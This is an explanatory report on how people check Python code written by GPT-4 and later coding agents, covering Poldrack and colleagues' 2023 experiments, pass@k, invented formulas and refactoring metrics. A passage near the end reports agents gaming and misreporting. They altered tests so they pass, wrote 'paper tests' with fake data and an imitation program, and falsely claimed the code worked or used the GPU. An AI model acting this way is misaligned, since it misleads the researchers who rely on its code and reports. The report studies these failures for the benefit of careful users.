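# Human checking of Python code written by GPT-4 and later models

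## What GPT-4 is and how generated code is checked

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and researchers soon began asking it to write working programs in Python, a language common in science and data analysis. In April 2023, Poldrack, Lu and Beguš published experiments on the resulting code in *AI-Assisted Coding*. They found the model powerful but concluded that its code still needed substantial human validation.

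In this report, human checking means any work a person does to decide whether to rely on generated code, such as running it, reading it, testing it, or comparing its results with a trusted source. This can take anywhere from a second to an afternoon of an expert's time.

### GPT-4 and its successors

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). Paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT, and OpenAI opened a waiting list for the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

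Almost nobody can use GPT-4 now. OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with the newer GPT-4o on 30 April 2025, according to the forum notice *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, and removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. GPT-4 remained available longer in the API. OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, records that the launch version, gpt-4-0314, closed on 26 March 2026. It also gave 23 October 2026 as the closing date for gpt-4-0613, the version behind the plain name "gpt-4", and by November OpenAI had dropped that version from the models still awaiting shutdown. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Anyone else repeating the 2023 experiments has to use a different system, so the published GPT-4 results are now a historical record.

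OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, dates to 17 November 2026.

### How a language model writes Python

Models of this kind write a program one token at a time (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*). A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the request and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After the words "import numpy as", for example, "np" is almost certain to come next, because nearly every public Python file that loads the numpy library continues that way.

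The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different programs. In the lecture slides *AI-assisted coding*, Poldrack asked GPT-4 for a random vegetable a hundred times and got broccoli 73 times, carrot 13 times and four other vegetables the rest of the time. When he fixed the seed, the number that starts the random draw, the answer was cucumber all hundred times.

GPT-4 writes a program without running it. In March 2023, a typical ChatGPT user copied the code out of the chat window, ran it, and pasted any error message back in. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model can be confidently wrong and does not take care to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake.

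A second limit comes from the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token of existing documents, the great majority of which date from before the end of September 2021. Python programs rely heavily on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and maintainers often rename or remove these functions. A model with old training data keeps using the old names, an error that Poldrack and colleagues often encountered. The documents also varied in quality. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that they included "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems", so GPT-4 can also produce a wrong method that many people have published.

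GPT-4's own confidence is an unreliable guide to which of its answers are doubtful. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its first stage of training, but considerably less so after the second, which uses human feedback to make the answers more helpful. Poldrack and colleagues also complain that GPT-4 presented its answers in the same manner however much support they had.

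Current systems partly overcome this. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code and use the result to revise its work before submitting it. According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the current 6.2 version, can install and test software and troubleshoot problems that appear on a screen. Training data are also more recent. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry and so not the most reliable source, gives that model's training cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before release, compared with about eighteen months for GPT-4.

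### A ladder of checks

Checks on code differ greatly in strength. The weakest shows only that the file parses, meaning that it obeys Python's grammar. Progressively stronger checks show that it runs without crashing, that it passes tests, and that it agrees with a reference implementation (a program that people already take as correct). In the strongest check, an expert reviews the method and accepts it.

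Five lines of Python are enough to show the gaps between the rungs. Suppose a researcher has measured the same quantity several times and asks for a function that reports how uncertain the average of her readings is. The model returns this:

```python
def uncertainty(readings):
    mean = sum(readings) / len(readings)
    squares = [(r - mean) ** 2 for r in readings]
    variance = sum(squares) / len(readings)
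    return variance ** 0.5
```

The function averages the readings, squares each reading's distance from that average, averages the squares and takes the square root. The code parses, but if the colon at the end of the first line were missing, Python would report a syntax error before running anything.

Changing "mean" to "average" in the third line only leaves a file that still parses, because the grammar does not require a name to refer to anything. The function crashes when it is called, because no value called "average" exists. Calls to library functions that no longer exist usually fail at this stage too. Whether the code runs also depends on the input. The code as printed works on three readings but crashes on an empty list, because it divides by zero.

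If the minus sign in the third line were instead a plus, the function would still run and return a number. To catch the error, someone needs to test a case with a known answer. Three readings of 5 do not vary, so the result should be 0. The printed version passes this test, but the version with the plus sign returns 10.

The printed function is still wrong. Python's own function for the standard deviation of a sample, `statistics.stdev`, can serve as a reference implementation. For the readings 2, 4 and 6, it returns 2, while the printed function returns about 1.63. The fourth line divides by the number of readings, but the standard formula for a sample divides by one less. The test with three 5s could not reveal this error because zero divided by either three or two is zero.

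With the divisor corrected, the function matches the reference, but it now crashes on a single reading, so a repair can make it necessary to repeat more basic checks. A statistician would still reject the function, because it returns the standard deviation, which measures how far individual readings scatter, and the researcher asked about their average, which varies less. She needs the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, or about 1.15 here. With a hundred readings, the function would overstate her uncertainty tenfold. The statistician would probably also ask whether the readings were independent, because the standard-error formula assumes they are and nobody can tell that from the code.

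The last two failures are of different kinds. Code is accurate if it produces the right output for its inputs, and valid if it uses the right method for the question asked, so that the output means what the user thinks it means. The corrected function computes a standard deviation accurately, but it is not a valid answer to the researcher's question. Poldrack and colleagues use both words in their conclusion without defining them. The distinction matters because tools that measure accuracy may not test validity at all.

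The ladder's order is a simplification. An expert can approve a method on paper but overlook a typing error that any test would catch, and a large set of tests can be stricter than a comparison with a reference program on two inputs. Working programmers also check for things that aren't on the ladder. Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently*, a guide updated in September 2026, defines code review as looking at a change before accepting it to confirm that it is correct, secure and maintainable. It recommends running automatic tools first and reserving human attention for the places where AI tends to go wrong.

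### Tests, oracles and coverage

A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. For the example above it takes one line:

```python
assert uncertainty([5, 5, 5]) == 0
```

The word "assert" makes Python stop with an error if the comparison fails. Once somebody has written such a line, a computer can easily run it thousands of times. The hard part is supplying the right answer, here 0. Programmers call the source of that answer the test oracle. It can be a person working the case out by hand, a formula, or a trusted program.

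An oracle can be wrong, or it can rest on different assumptions from the code. In an example from Poldrack, GPT-4 wrote a function to calculate escape velocity, the speed an object needs to leave a planet for good, and a test of that function for Jupiter. The test failed because the function returned 60.2 kilometres per second and the test expected 59.6. Both numbers are defensible. The function had been given Jupiter's average radius, while the expected value is close to the 59.5 in a NASA fact sheet, which fits the larger radius at the equator. The failure showed only that the function and the test disagreed, and someone who knew about planetary radii had to work out why.

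Coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. It is a popular indicator of how thorough a set of tests is because software can measure it automatically. No test can find a fault in a line that never runs, so low coverage means that faults could go undetected. But coverage is easy to overrate, because tests can execute every line without showing that the results are right. The single test with three 5s executes all five lines of the function and therefore has a coverage of 100%, yet it did not detect the wrong divisor or the wrong method.

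In the same slides, Poldrack argues that language models are most useful where work is hard to produce and relatively easy to verify. He says code fits this description because checking syntax is trivial and writing automated tests is usually straightforward. His argument clearly holds for the lower levels of checking. It is weaker at the higher levels, because a test needs an oracle (a way to determine the correct result) and somebody has to know what question the code was meant to answer. In the example, the expert's objection took more knowledge than writing the function did.

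### Measuring success with pass@k

To compare models, researchers need a score that they can compute over many tasks. An early approach compared the generated program's text with that of a reference solution, but many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, and published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 67% of these problems, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

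Since the same request can yield good and bad programs, the score has to state how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a task. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for the task, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the selections with at least one success. The final score is the average over all tasks.

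If 3 of 10 programs pass (n = 10, c = 3), the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 for one attempt. This is pass@1, the plain success rate. For two attempts, there are 45 possible pairs and 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For five attempts, it is about 0.92. A shortcut for two attempts, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51. It allows the same failed program to be picked twice, and its estimates are too low on average.

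So a model that fails seven times in ten can post a score of 92%. Chen and colleagues are candid about what this means: pass@k describes the best of k programs as picked by an oracle that already has the tests. Their own results show how much the picking matters. Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for code, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one program each. With a hundred programs per problem, and the tests available to choose among them, the figure rose to 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, it reached only 44.5%. Most of the gain came from having a checker, and a user with a new problem usually has no such tests to hand. (Users who need every attempt to succeed want a different measure, Pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts do.)

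Pass@k also counts a program as correct if it passes tests that miss its errors. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that such measures depend heavily on test quality and apply only to code that can run. The uncertainty function, for example, would have counted as correct under its one test despite its wrong divisor.

The pass rate also depends on how the request is worded. Jadhav and colleagues asked OpenAI models for the same programs while varying the output format, the model's assigned role and the urgency of the request. For the small model GPT-4o-mini, one combination of the three lowered pass@1 by 12 percentage points more than expected from their separate effects. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect.

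### The claim of April 2023

Poldrack and colleagues wrote that "humans must remain in the loop" to ensure accurate code. They tested GPT-4, then the newest model available, with prompts they thought could have been better, so they asked readers to treat their results as a lower bound on its performance. In its technical report, OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, similarly called for great care with the model's outputs where the stakes are high and named human review as one possible precaution.

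The claim may mean that GPT-4 made too many mistakes, in which case a better model could make the claim obsolete. It may also mean that a person has something the model lacks, such as knowledge of the exact question behind a request or an independent source of right answers. A model doesn't automatically gain either by getting better at programming, although an agent could ask the user what the question is and search for a source of answers.

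People disagreed from the start about whether a model could do the checking itself. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable of checking its own work" when set up as a grader, but Poldrack warns in slides against trusting AI systems to test themselves. Each of the following sections covers one body of evidence on the 2023 claim, beginning with the thirty-two data-science requests that Poldrack and colleagues put to GPT-4.

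## Thirty-two data-science requests put to GPT-4

Poldrack wrote the thirty-two requests in March 2023 and typed each one into a fresh ChatGPT conversation. If the code failed, he described the problem to GPT-4 and tried again. If he had no working program after about five minutes, he recorded the problem as unsolved. Poldrack and colleagues wanted to imitate a researcher who has little practice writing prompts and needs a script for ordinary work.

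GPT-4 solved 12 of the 32 problems on the first prompt (37.5%) and another 11 after two to eight prompts, for a total of 23 (72%). Poldrack abandoned the other nine. The programs were short, with a median of 69 lines, but the session took several hours, he recalls in *Coding with AI*, a chapter of his online textbook *Better Code, Better Science*. He had no access to the API at the time, so the team found someone who did for the paper's other experiments, in which GPT-4 rewrote other people's code and tested its own.

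In their lecture slides, Poldrack and colleagues count a request as solved if the code ran without errors and gave a result reasonably close to the intended one, in Poldrack's own subjective judgment. On the ladder of checks, this combines running the program with having someone who knows the field look at the output. That is much better than no check, but weaker than comparison with a reference implementation, which they describe for only one of the 23 successes.

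### Which requests GPT-4 could handle

The paper's appendix prints every request with the number of prompts it took.

| Outcome | Requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first prompt | 12 | find topics in 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers; write principal component analysis from scratch; turn an image into text characters |
| Solved in two or three prompts | 7 | convert a Markdown document to PDF; implement the PC algorithm, which infers causes from data |
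| Solved in four to eight prompts | 4 | add p-values to a regression class (4); fit a hurdle model (4); collect authors' email addresses from the web (7); compute complexity scores for a folder of Python files (8) |
| Abandoned | 9 | plot the logistic map; train a small transformer; download forty years of weather reports; fit a drift diffusion model |

One of GPT-4's best first-prompt successes was a simulation of overfitting, which happens when a model fits the noise in its data. GPT-4 had to generate 32 pairs of correlated numbers, fit a straight line and two curves to them, and measure the errors on the original data and on fresh data. In the output on the slides, the most flexible curve has the smallest error on the original data (0.51, against 0.59 for the line) and the largest on the fresh data (0.97, against 0.74). Any statistician would expect this pattern, so a quick look at these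 four errors is a fairly strong check on the code.

In two other requests that GPT-4 solved immediately, Poldrack also asked for a test of the code. One was for a function that checks whether a causal diagram makes two sets of variables independent, with a test comparing its results with those of NetworkX, an established library. The other was for a statistical model of response times, with a test on simulated data whose true values were known. Poldrack, a psychologist who teaches researchers to write better code, knew to ask for these tests, but the novice he was imitating might not have.

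A task's apparent difficulty was a poor guide to whether GPT-4 would succeed. The nine failures include the logistic map, a single line of arithmetic in which each new value is r·x·(1 − x). Yet GPT-4 wrote principal component analysis by power iteration from scratch on the first prompt, although it needs a fair amount of linear algebra.

Familiarity explains more, but not everything. Power iteration is in many textbooks and public programs, while several of the abandoned tasks are specialist, such as a diffusion model with collapsing boundaries or a plot known to some psychologists as the corridor of stability. But the logistic map is also famous, so familiarity can't explain that failure. According to the slides, which don't identify the request, one of the nine failures was a system problem with a required library, so it may have had little to do with GPT-4.

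### What went wrong

When Poldrack needed a second prompt, it was often because GPT-4's code used outdated library functions or datasets. Usually the program crashed, Poldrack reported the error, and GPT-4 tried another way. This did not always work. For example, GPT-4 never produced a transformer (the type of neural network GPT-4 is based on) that ran under the latest version of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

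The slides list other common faults. GPT-4 confused data types, for instance by treating a list as a dictionary. It used packages and methods that did not exist, and it chose statistical methods that did not suit the data. In the weather request, it used the wrong labels to query the database of NOAA, the US weather agency, and Poldrack could not easily find the right ones. He did not investigate some of the other failures deeply enough to find their cause.

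These faults take very different amounts of human effort to deal with. A missing function causes an error as soon as the program runs, and the error message often includes the function's name. A wrong database label requires the user to read documentation. An unsuitable method may run without any sign that something is wrong.

Calls to missing functions have also become easier to avoid, because current agents can look up a library's documentation. A talk at SciPy (2026), a conference on scientific Python, described a proficiency test for Starsim, a library for modelling disease. Claude Opus did better than the other models, but giving a model tools improved results more than choosing the best model did. Benchmarks of library-heavy tasks have measured the problem on a larger scale.

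### An invented formula for response times

The fourth request led to a mathematical failure. GPT-4 had to simulate 1,000 trials of a drift diffusion model and then estimate the model's parameters by a method called EZ-diffusion.

Psychologists use the drift diffusion model for quick choices between two options, such as whether a string of letters is a word. In the model, noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the matching answer. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up, so a higher v means better information or an easier task. The boundary separation a measures caution. Careful people wait for more evidence, so they answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes. The nondecision time T is the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the letters and pressing the button. With these three numbers, a psychologist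 can tell whether a person is slow because the task is hard or because they are cautious.

Fitting the full model takes a lot of data and computing. EZ-diffusion simplifies it until three formulas suffice. They need only the proportion of correct answers P, and the mean M and variance V of the response times for correct answers, measured in seconds. With L = ln(P / (1 − P)) and a scaling constant s, which psychologists usually set to 0.1, the formulas for P above one half are:

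v = s · [ L · (P − ½ − P(1 − P)L) / V ]^(1/4)

a = s²L / v

T = M − (2P − 1) · a / (2v)

GPT-4's first program searched for the parameters by numerical optimisation instead of using these formulas. Numerical optimisation means trying values, measuring how badly each set fits, and moving towards better ones. It is a valid method. Poldrack (2026), in *Neural Strategies*, compares it with a formula on a much simpler problem, finding the mean and spread of a bell curve. The two results agreed to about four decimal places, but the search took about ten times as long. A search can also settle on a poor answer when the problem is complicated, and EZ-diffusion exists so that researchers can avoid searching.

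Poldrack then asked for a closed-form solution, one that a formula gives directly, based on the original paper. GPT-4 supplied one. In the same notation, the code on the slides computes:

v = √π · [ 4P(1 − P) / (V/M² − 1) ]^(1/4)

a = M(1 − 2P) · v / (4P(1 − P))

z = a / 2

This resembles mathematics from a journal article only in having a fourth root in the right place and using the right three measurements.

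An example with a known answer shows the difference. A process with a drift rate of 0.1, a boundary separation of 0.14 and a nondecision time of 0.3 seconds produces, over very many trials, an accuracy of 0.802, a variance of 0.112 and a mean of 0.723. With the correct formulas, L is 1.399. The part in round brackets is 0.302 − 0.222, or 0.080. Multiplying by L and dividing by V gives 0.998, whose fourth root is 0.999, so the drift rate is 0.0999. The boundary separation is 0.1400 and the nondecision time is 0.3000, so the method recovers all three values almost exactly.

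In GPT-4's formula, the numerator is 4 × 0.802 × 0.198, or 0.635, and the denominator is 0.112/0.723² − 1, or −0.786. The fraction is −0.808, which has no real fourth root. The code uses the numpy library, which returns "nan" (not a number) and prints a warning, but the program keeps running. The boundary separation depends on the drift rate, so it and z also become nan.

The fraction is negative whenever the standard deviation of the response times is smaller than their mean, as it normally is in these experiments, so this example is not unusual. If the times varied enough to make the fraction positive, the boundary separation would be negative for anyone who got more than half the answers right, and a distance cannot be negative. A psychologist might also notice that V/M² stays the same when every response takes twice as long, so GPT-4's formula would give the same drift rate to two equally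 accurate people even if one took twice as long over every response.

The user could have checked GPT-4's function in a minute with an online calculator. Wagenmakers, one of the three psychologists who published the method in 2007, provides the calculator in *The EZ-Diffusion Model*. It takes the three measurements and returns the three parameters, which the user could have compared with the function's output for the same measurements.

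It also comes with a warning about units. A user who recorded times in milliseconds must divide the variance by 1,000,000 to convert it to seconds squared. If she divides by 1,000, which is correct for the mean, a correct function will return a drift rate of 0.018 in the example above, less than a fifth of the true value, and checking the code alone would not reveal the mistake.

The request itself was also flawed. The user asked for the drift rate, the boundary separation and the starting point, which is the place between the boundaries where the evidence begins. EZ-diffusion estimates the first two and the nondecision time, but it assumes that the starting point is exactly halfway between the boundaries. The last line of GPT-4's formula, z = a/2, only states this assumption. No program could have estimated the starting point with EZ-diffusion, and GPT-4 should have told the user so.

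### A hurdle model that fitted well

Poldrack caught the error in the diffusion formula and counted that request as a failure. Request 18, for a hurdle model, is more worrying because it was counted as a success.

Statisticians use hurdle models for counts with many zeros, such as the number of cigarettes each adult in a survey smoked yesterday. One part of the model covers whether a person smoked at all, and the other covers how many cigarettes the smokers had. The second part needs a truncated distribution, one that excludes zero, because everyone it covers smoked at least one cigarette.

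GPT-4 had trouble producing a working program. At one point the code stopped with an error because every data point it received fell on the same side of the hurdle, so the first part of the model had no second group to distinguish. The slides also show a version that used ordinary linear regression for the second part. Poldrack eventually compared a working program with a reference implementation in the statistical language R, using mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and data.

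In the first comparison, the Python program's error was 7.75 and the reference program's was 109, a suspiciously large fourteenfold difference. The name of a later R script suggests that Poldrack had scored the two programs on different data. After more debugging, which he did without GPT-4, the errors were 5.20 for the Python program and 5.05 for the reference, a difference of about 3%.

GPT-4's program still used the wrong method. It fitted two separate models and then combined their predictions. Poldrack and colleagues explain that the usual procedure fits both parts together, by finding the parameters that make all the data most likely.

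That explanation is probably incomplete. In a standard hurdle model, the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, one containing only the first part's parameters and the other only the second's. Maximising each term separately gives the same answer as maximising the sum, so fitting the parts separately is fine if the second part uses a truncated distribution. The more likely problem is a second part without truncation, as in the version with linear regression.

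A check on predictions can miss such an error. Suppose the smokers averaged two cigarettes each, and the analyst models their counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts. Its single parameter, λ, is its mean. Without truncation, the best estimate of λ is 2, and the model implies that 13.5% of the smokers had no cigarettes, which is absurd. With truncation, the estimate is about 1.59, and the average after removing the zeros is again 2. Both versions predict two cigarettes per smoker and have identical squared errors, but the first estimate of λ is about a quarter higher, and λ may be the number the researcher wants to publish.

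GPT-4 had probably learned the method from public code. Poldrack and colleagues found the same mistake in a number of programs on GitHub, and according to the slides, every other Python version of the model there had it. If so, a user who compared GPT-4's program with another of those versions would have found that they agreed. The comparison with R worked because somebody had written the R program independently and got the method right.

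The appendix nevertheless lists the hurdle model as solved in four prompts. This is consistent with the definition of success, because the program ran and its output was close to the intended result. In this report's terms, the program was not valid, although its predictions were nearly accurate.

### What the 72% measures

There are other reasons besides weak prompts to treat the results as a lower bound. Poldrack and colleagues leave open whether starting a new conversation would have solved some of the failed problems. On the slides, the nine abandoned problems received between one and four follow-up prompts each, while two of the successes needed seven and eight prompts in total. Poldrack might well have solved a few more problems with further prompts. A model given the error messages from its code would presumably have fixed many crashes without human help.

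If success requires a valid method, the hurdle model doesn't count and the total falls from 23 to at most 22. The true figure could be lower, since Poldrack and colleagues report no such comparison for the other successes. So 72% may well be a lower bound on how often GPT-4 could produce a program that ran and looked right, but not on how often the program used a valid method.

The sample is also small, and one person chose it. Even if the 32 requests were a random sample from a larger pool of tasks, 23 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

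Each request also had only one run, and chance plays a part in what a model writes. In Better Code, Better Science, Poldrack describes asking GPT-4o twice, in the same words, for a function to compute a linear regression. The first version added an intercept, the constant term that lets the fitted line cross the axis anywhere. The second left it out, so it gives wrong results unless the user has already put a constant into the data. In a later batch of ten runs, where he had first asked an unrelated question about Python style, one run returned a function that correctly computes an average but has nothing to do with regression.

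GPT-4 presented the invented diffusion formula in the same matter-of-fact tone as its correct programs, and the slides point out that this tone tends to imply confidence. A human assistant who was unsure of a formula might say so, and the researcher would know where to focus her checking. Without such signals, she has to verify every answer, as Poldrack concluded.

### Poldrack's advice after two more years

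By 2025 Poldrack was working with coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives advice on writing scientific software that people will use more than once. The rules are based on the group's experience, and no experiment has shown that following them reduces mistakes.

The first rule is to learn about the problem, including the usual methods and existing programs that could serve as models, before writing any code. For the diffusion request, that would have meant finding the 2007 formulas first. Another rule is for researchers to write down what the tests should check before the agent writes the program, and to watch those tests closely. Agents sometimes alter a test so that it passes, or fill it with made-up data and dummy functions. Bridgeford and colleagues call these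 "paper tests". In one of Poldrack's projects, Claude Code put a complete imitation of the program inside the test file, and every test passed before the real program existed.

Another rule is to distrust an agent's claims of success and test the result independently. The scientist remains responsible for the code, and the group does not accept "AI wrote it" as a defence for a flawed method.

Better Code, Better Science describes a case in which reading the code revealed faults that the tests had not covered. Claude Code had written a function that computes correlations between the columns of two tables using the graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The GPU only helped with large tables, so Poldrack asked for an automatic switch to the ordinary method below 2,500 columns. Claude reported that all tests passed. Poldrack saw no change in speed on small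 tables, read the code and found two faults. The switch used the total number of columns in both tables instead of the larger of the two counts, and the code mishandled the case of a single table.

His largest failure came from a request with a false premise. He wanted a faster Python version of randomise, a program in the brain-imaging package FSL. The program shuffles the data thousands of times and refits a statistical model each time to estimate how often chance alone produces a result as strong as the real one. He asked a language model whether this would suit the GPU in his Mac laptop. The answer was yes, and he accepted it because he knew little about GPUs.

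Claude Code soon produced a program that ran, but quick tests showed that it was very slow and, despite Claude's claims, did not use the GPU. After more work, the program used the GPU but was still about five times slower than the FSL original. Claude traced the delay to one step, which identifies connected clusters of points in the brain, but could not speed it up. Rewriting that step in C++, a faster language, did not work well either, and Claude kept breaking other parts of the program while trying to fix it.

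Poldrack then narrowed the task to the clustering step and gave Claude a paper describing a GPU algorithm for it. The new code was slower than the ordinary version. Claude did not conclude that the algorithm depended on features of Nvidia's chips that Apple's chips lack until he gave it a link to the program that accompanied the paper. This explanation also came from Claude, so the account is weaker evidence for the cause of the port's failure than for the failure itself.

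The textbook gives the time lost as several days, while Poldrack's December 2025 article for *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience magazine, mentions several hours of debugging. He blames his own lack of knowledge, since he would have known that the plan could not work if he had been a little more familiar with the two kinds of chip. Claude could run its code and measure its speed, which helped to show that something was wrong, but it did not question the plan until very late.

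In another project, Poldrack asked Claude Code for a tool that extracts signals from chosen regions of a brain scan. It did not work as promised at first, and he had to track down a few problems, but he had a working tool by the end of the day without having touched any Python. He thinks such projects are likely to succeed because they build on well-documented tools and resemble work that is common on GitHub, which fits the rough pattern seen in 2023.

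Other researchers have since become more positive. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, writes that Claude Code can run a regression on a file of survey data and plot the results better and faster than he could. He still does not trust language models to summarise a literature without extensive checking. Cohen, in *Claude the scientist(?)*, had found AI-written code bloated and faulty for years, but writes that Claude suddenly became "a very competent coder" around March 2026. He says its code is still bloated but now works.

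A current agent would probably handle many of the crashes and outdated functions of 2023 easily. The two reports are weaker evidence about validity, because each is one researcher's judgment that the code works, and the hurdle model was counted as a success on the same kind of judgment.

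## GPT-4 rewriting other people's code and testing its own

In their other two experiments, Poldrack and colleagues sent requests to GPT-4 through the API and scored the results with software rather than Poldrack's subjective judgment. GPT-4 rewrote Python files that other people had published on GitHub, and it wrote a hundred new programs, each with its own tests. Scoring with software makes the results easier to reproduce, but they cover only what software can measure.

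### Rewriting 274 files from GitHub

Refactoring means making code easier to read or maintain without changing what it does. Poldrack and colleagues tried refactoring with GPT-4 because its code looked much more readable than research code they had come across or written themselves.

Poldrack and colleagues downloaded more than 2,000 Python files, no more than one from each repository. They removed files that had no functions, looked machine-generated or deliberately obscure, or contained text in languages other than English. They also removed files shorter than 200 tokens or longer than 2,500, which left 274. According to their slides, they asked GPT-4 to make the code in each file "more readable, adding or rewriting comments as needed".

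GPT-4 helped most with style. The team measured this with flake8, a program that reads a Python file without running it and lists departures from the usual conventions, such as lines that are too long. The median number of flake8 messages per line fell from 0.23 to 0.09. The team used another program, Radon, for the remaining metrics.

| Metric | Original | GPT-4's version | Cohen's d | Corrected p-value |
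|---|---|---|---|---|
| flake8 messages per line | 0.237 | 0.089 | 0.50 | below .001 |
| Maintainability index | 70.3 | 74.1 | 0.33 | below .001 |
| Logical lines of code | 46.0 | 43.4 | 0.27 | below .001 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity | 3.46 | 3.28 | 0.18 | .006 |
| Halstead difficulty | 3.21 | 3.09 | 0.16 | .012 |
| Halstead bugs | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.13 | .045 |
| Number of comments | 7.8 | 7.1 | 0.08 | .196 |

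Cohen's d is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the gains are small except in style.

Poldrack and colleagues write that all the Radon metrics differed significantly, with effects from 0.13 to 0.33, but their table gives p = .196 and d = 0.08 for the number of comments. They also label the table's columns as medians but call the values means in the text. The printed value of 46.022 lines must be some kind of mean, because a median number of lines would be a whole number or end in .5. Neither slip changes the overall result. GPT-4 left slightly fewer comments, which is a little odd because the request invited more. It may have put some of its explanations in multi-line strings, which Python programmers often use to describe functions and which Radon does not count as comments.

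### What the metrics count

A logical line contains exactly one statement. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics* counts each "if", each loop, each "and" or "or", and a few other constructs as decisions. A function with four "ifs" has a complexity of 5. If a programmer splits it into two functions with two "ifs" each, the average complexity per function falls from 5 to 3, although the program still makes the same four decisions.

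The Halstead metrics treat a program as a collection of operators, such as + and /, and operands, the things that operators act on. If there are N of them in total, of which η are different, the volume is

V = N · log₂ η

Halstead difficulty is half the number of different operators, multiplied by the average number of times each operand appears. Halstead "bugs" is meant to estimate how many errors the code contains, but it is just the volume, V, divided by 3000. The fall from 0.081 to 0.068 therefore means that the average volume fell from about 243 to 204, and does not show that any errors were removed. Correcting the divisor in the uncertainty function shown earlier adds a minus sign and a 1, which raises the estimated number of bugs even though the change fixes a real one.

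The maintainability index combines several of these measures:

MI = 100 · [171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin(√(2.4 C))] / 171

Here V is the Halstead volume, G the total cyclomatic complexity and L the number of source lines. C is the percentage of comment lines, which Radon converts to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. Negative results become 0.

Adding one comment to a 100-line file that has none raises C from 0 to 1%, the sine term from 0 to about 10.2, and the index by about 6 points. GPT-4's average improvement was 3.8 points. The comment's content and accuracy do not affect the index. Radon's documentation calls the index "a very experimental metric" and advises readers to take it less seriously than the other metrics, yet the index shows the largest gain of the six Radon metrics.

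### The missing check on behaviour

Nobody tested whether the rewritten files still did what the originals did, and Poldrack and colleagues emphasise that their results do not assess accuracy. Refactoring means improving code without changing its behaviour, but a rewrite that dropped half of a program's features would probably have scored very well, with fewer lines, lower volume and a higher maintainability index.

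The only evidence comes from the most basic check, for syntax errors. According to the slides, 97% of the rewrites had none. The team had excluded any original file with syntax errors, so GPT-4 introduced them into about eight files, which Python could no longer read.

Checking the rest would have been laborious, since files from GitHub often need other files, data or libraries to run. But in principle, refactored code is one of the easier kinds to check, because its behavior can be compared with the original program's. Several researchers have since tested whether refactored code still works, using code that comes with tests.

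In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave a model 100 Python classes (a class bundles data with the functions that work on it) and asked for ten rewrites of each. They call the model GPT-4o, but they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On average, 84.4% of the rewrites passed all the tests. For 80% of the classes, all ten rewrites passed, and for 89%, at least one did.

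One failure came from a hotel booking system. If a guest tries to check in to more rooms than she booked, the original code returns False and leaves the booking unchanged. If the numbers match, it deletes the booking, and if she takes fewer rooms, it subtracts them from the booking. The model replaced these tangled conditions with four neat helper functions, but it kept only two cases, equal and not equal. A guest who had booked two rooms and tried to check in to three would now succeed, and the system would record that she had minus one room left. A reader could easily prefer the new version, which would also score better on most style metrics.

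Like Poldrack and colleagues, Midolo and colleagues found fewer style warnings after the rewrite. They also estimated readability with a tool trained on human ratings, and the score fell for 71% of the classes. The average fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, and such tools are poor at predicting how well people understand code. The result is still a reason to doubt that fewer warnings mean more readable code.

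Stronger models break less code when they rewrite it. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, used Python solutions to programming contests, which come with tests. Five medium-sized models broke between 24% and 58% of 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke about 15% of a sample of 1,000. The same model broke only 4.5% when it worked inside the agent Claude Code, even though the researchers had stopped the agent from running commands, so it could not test its changes.

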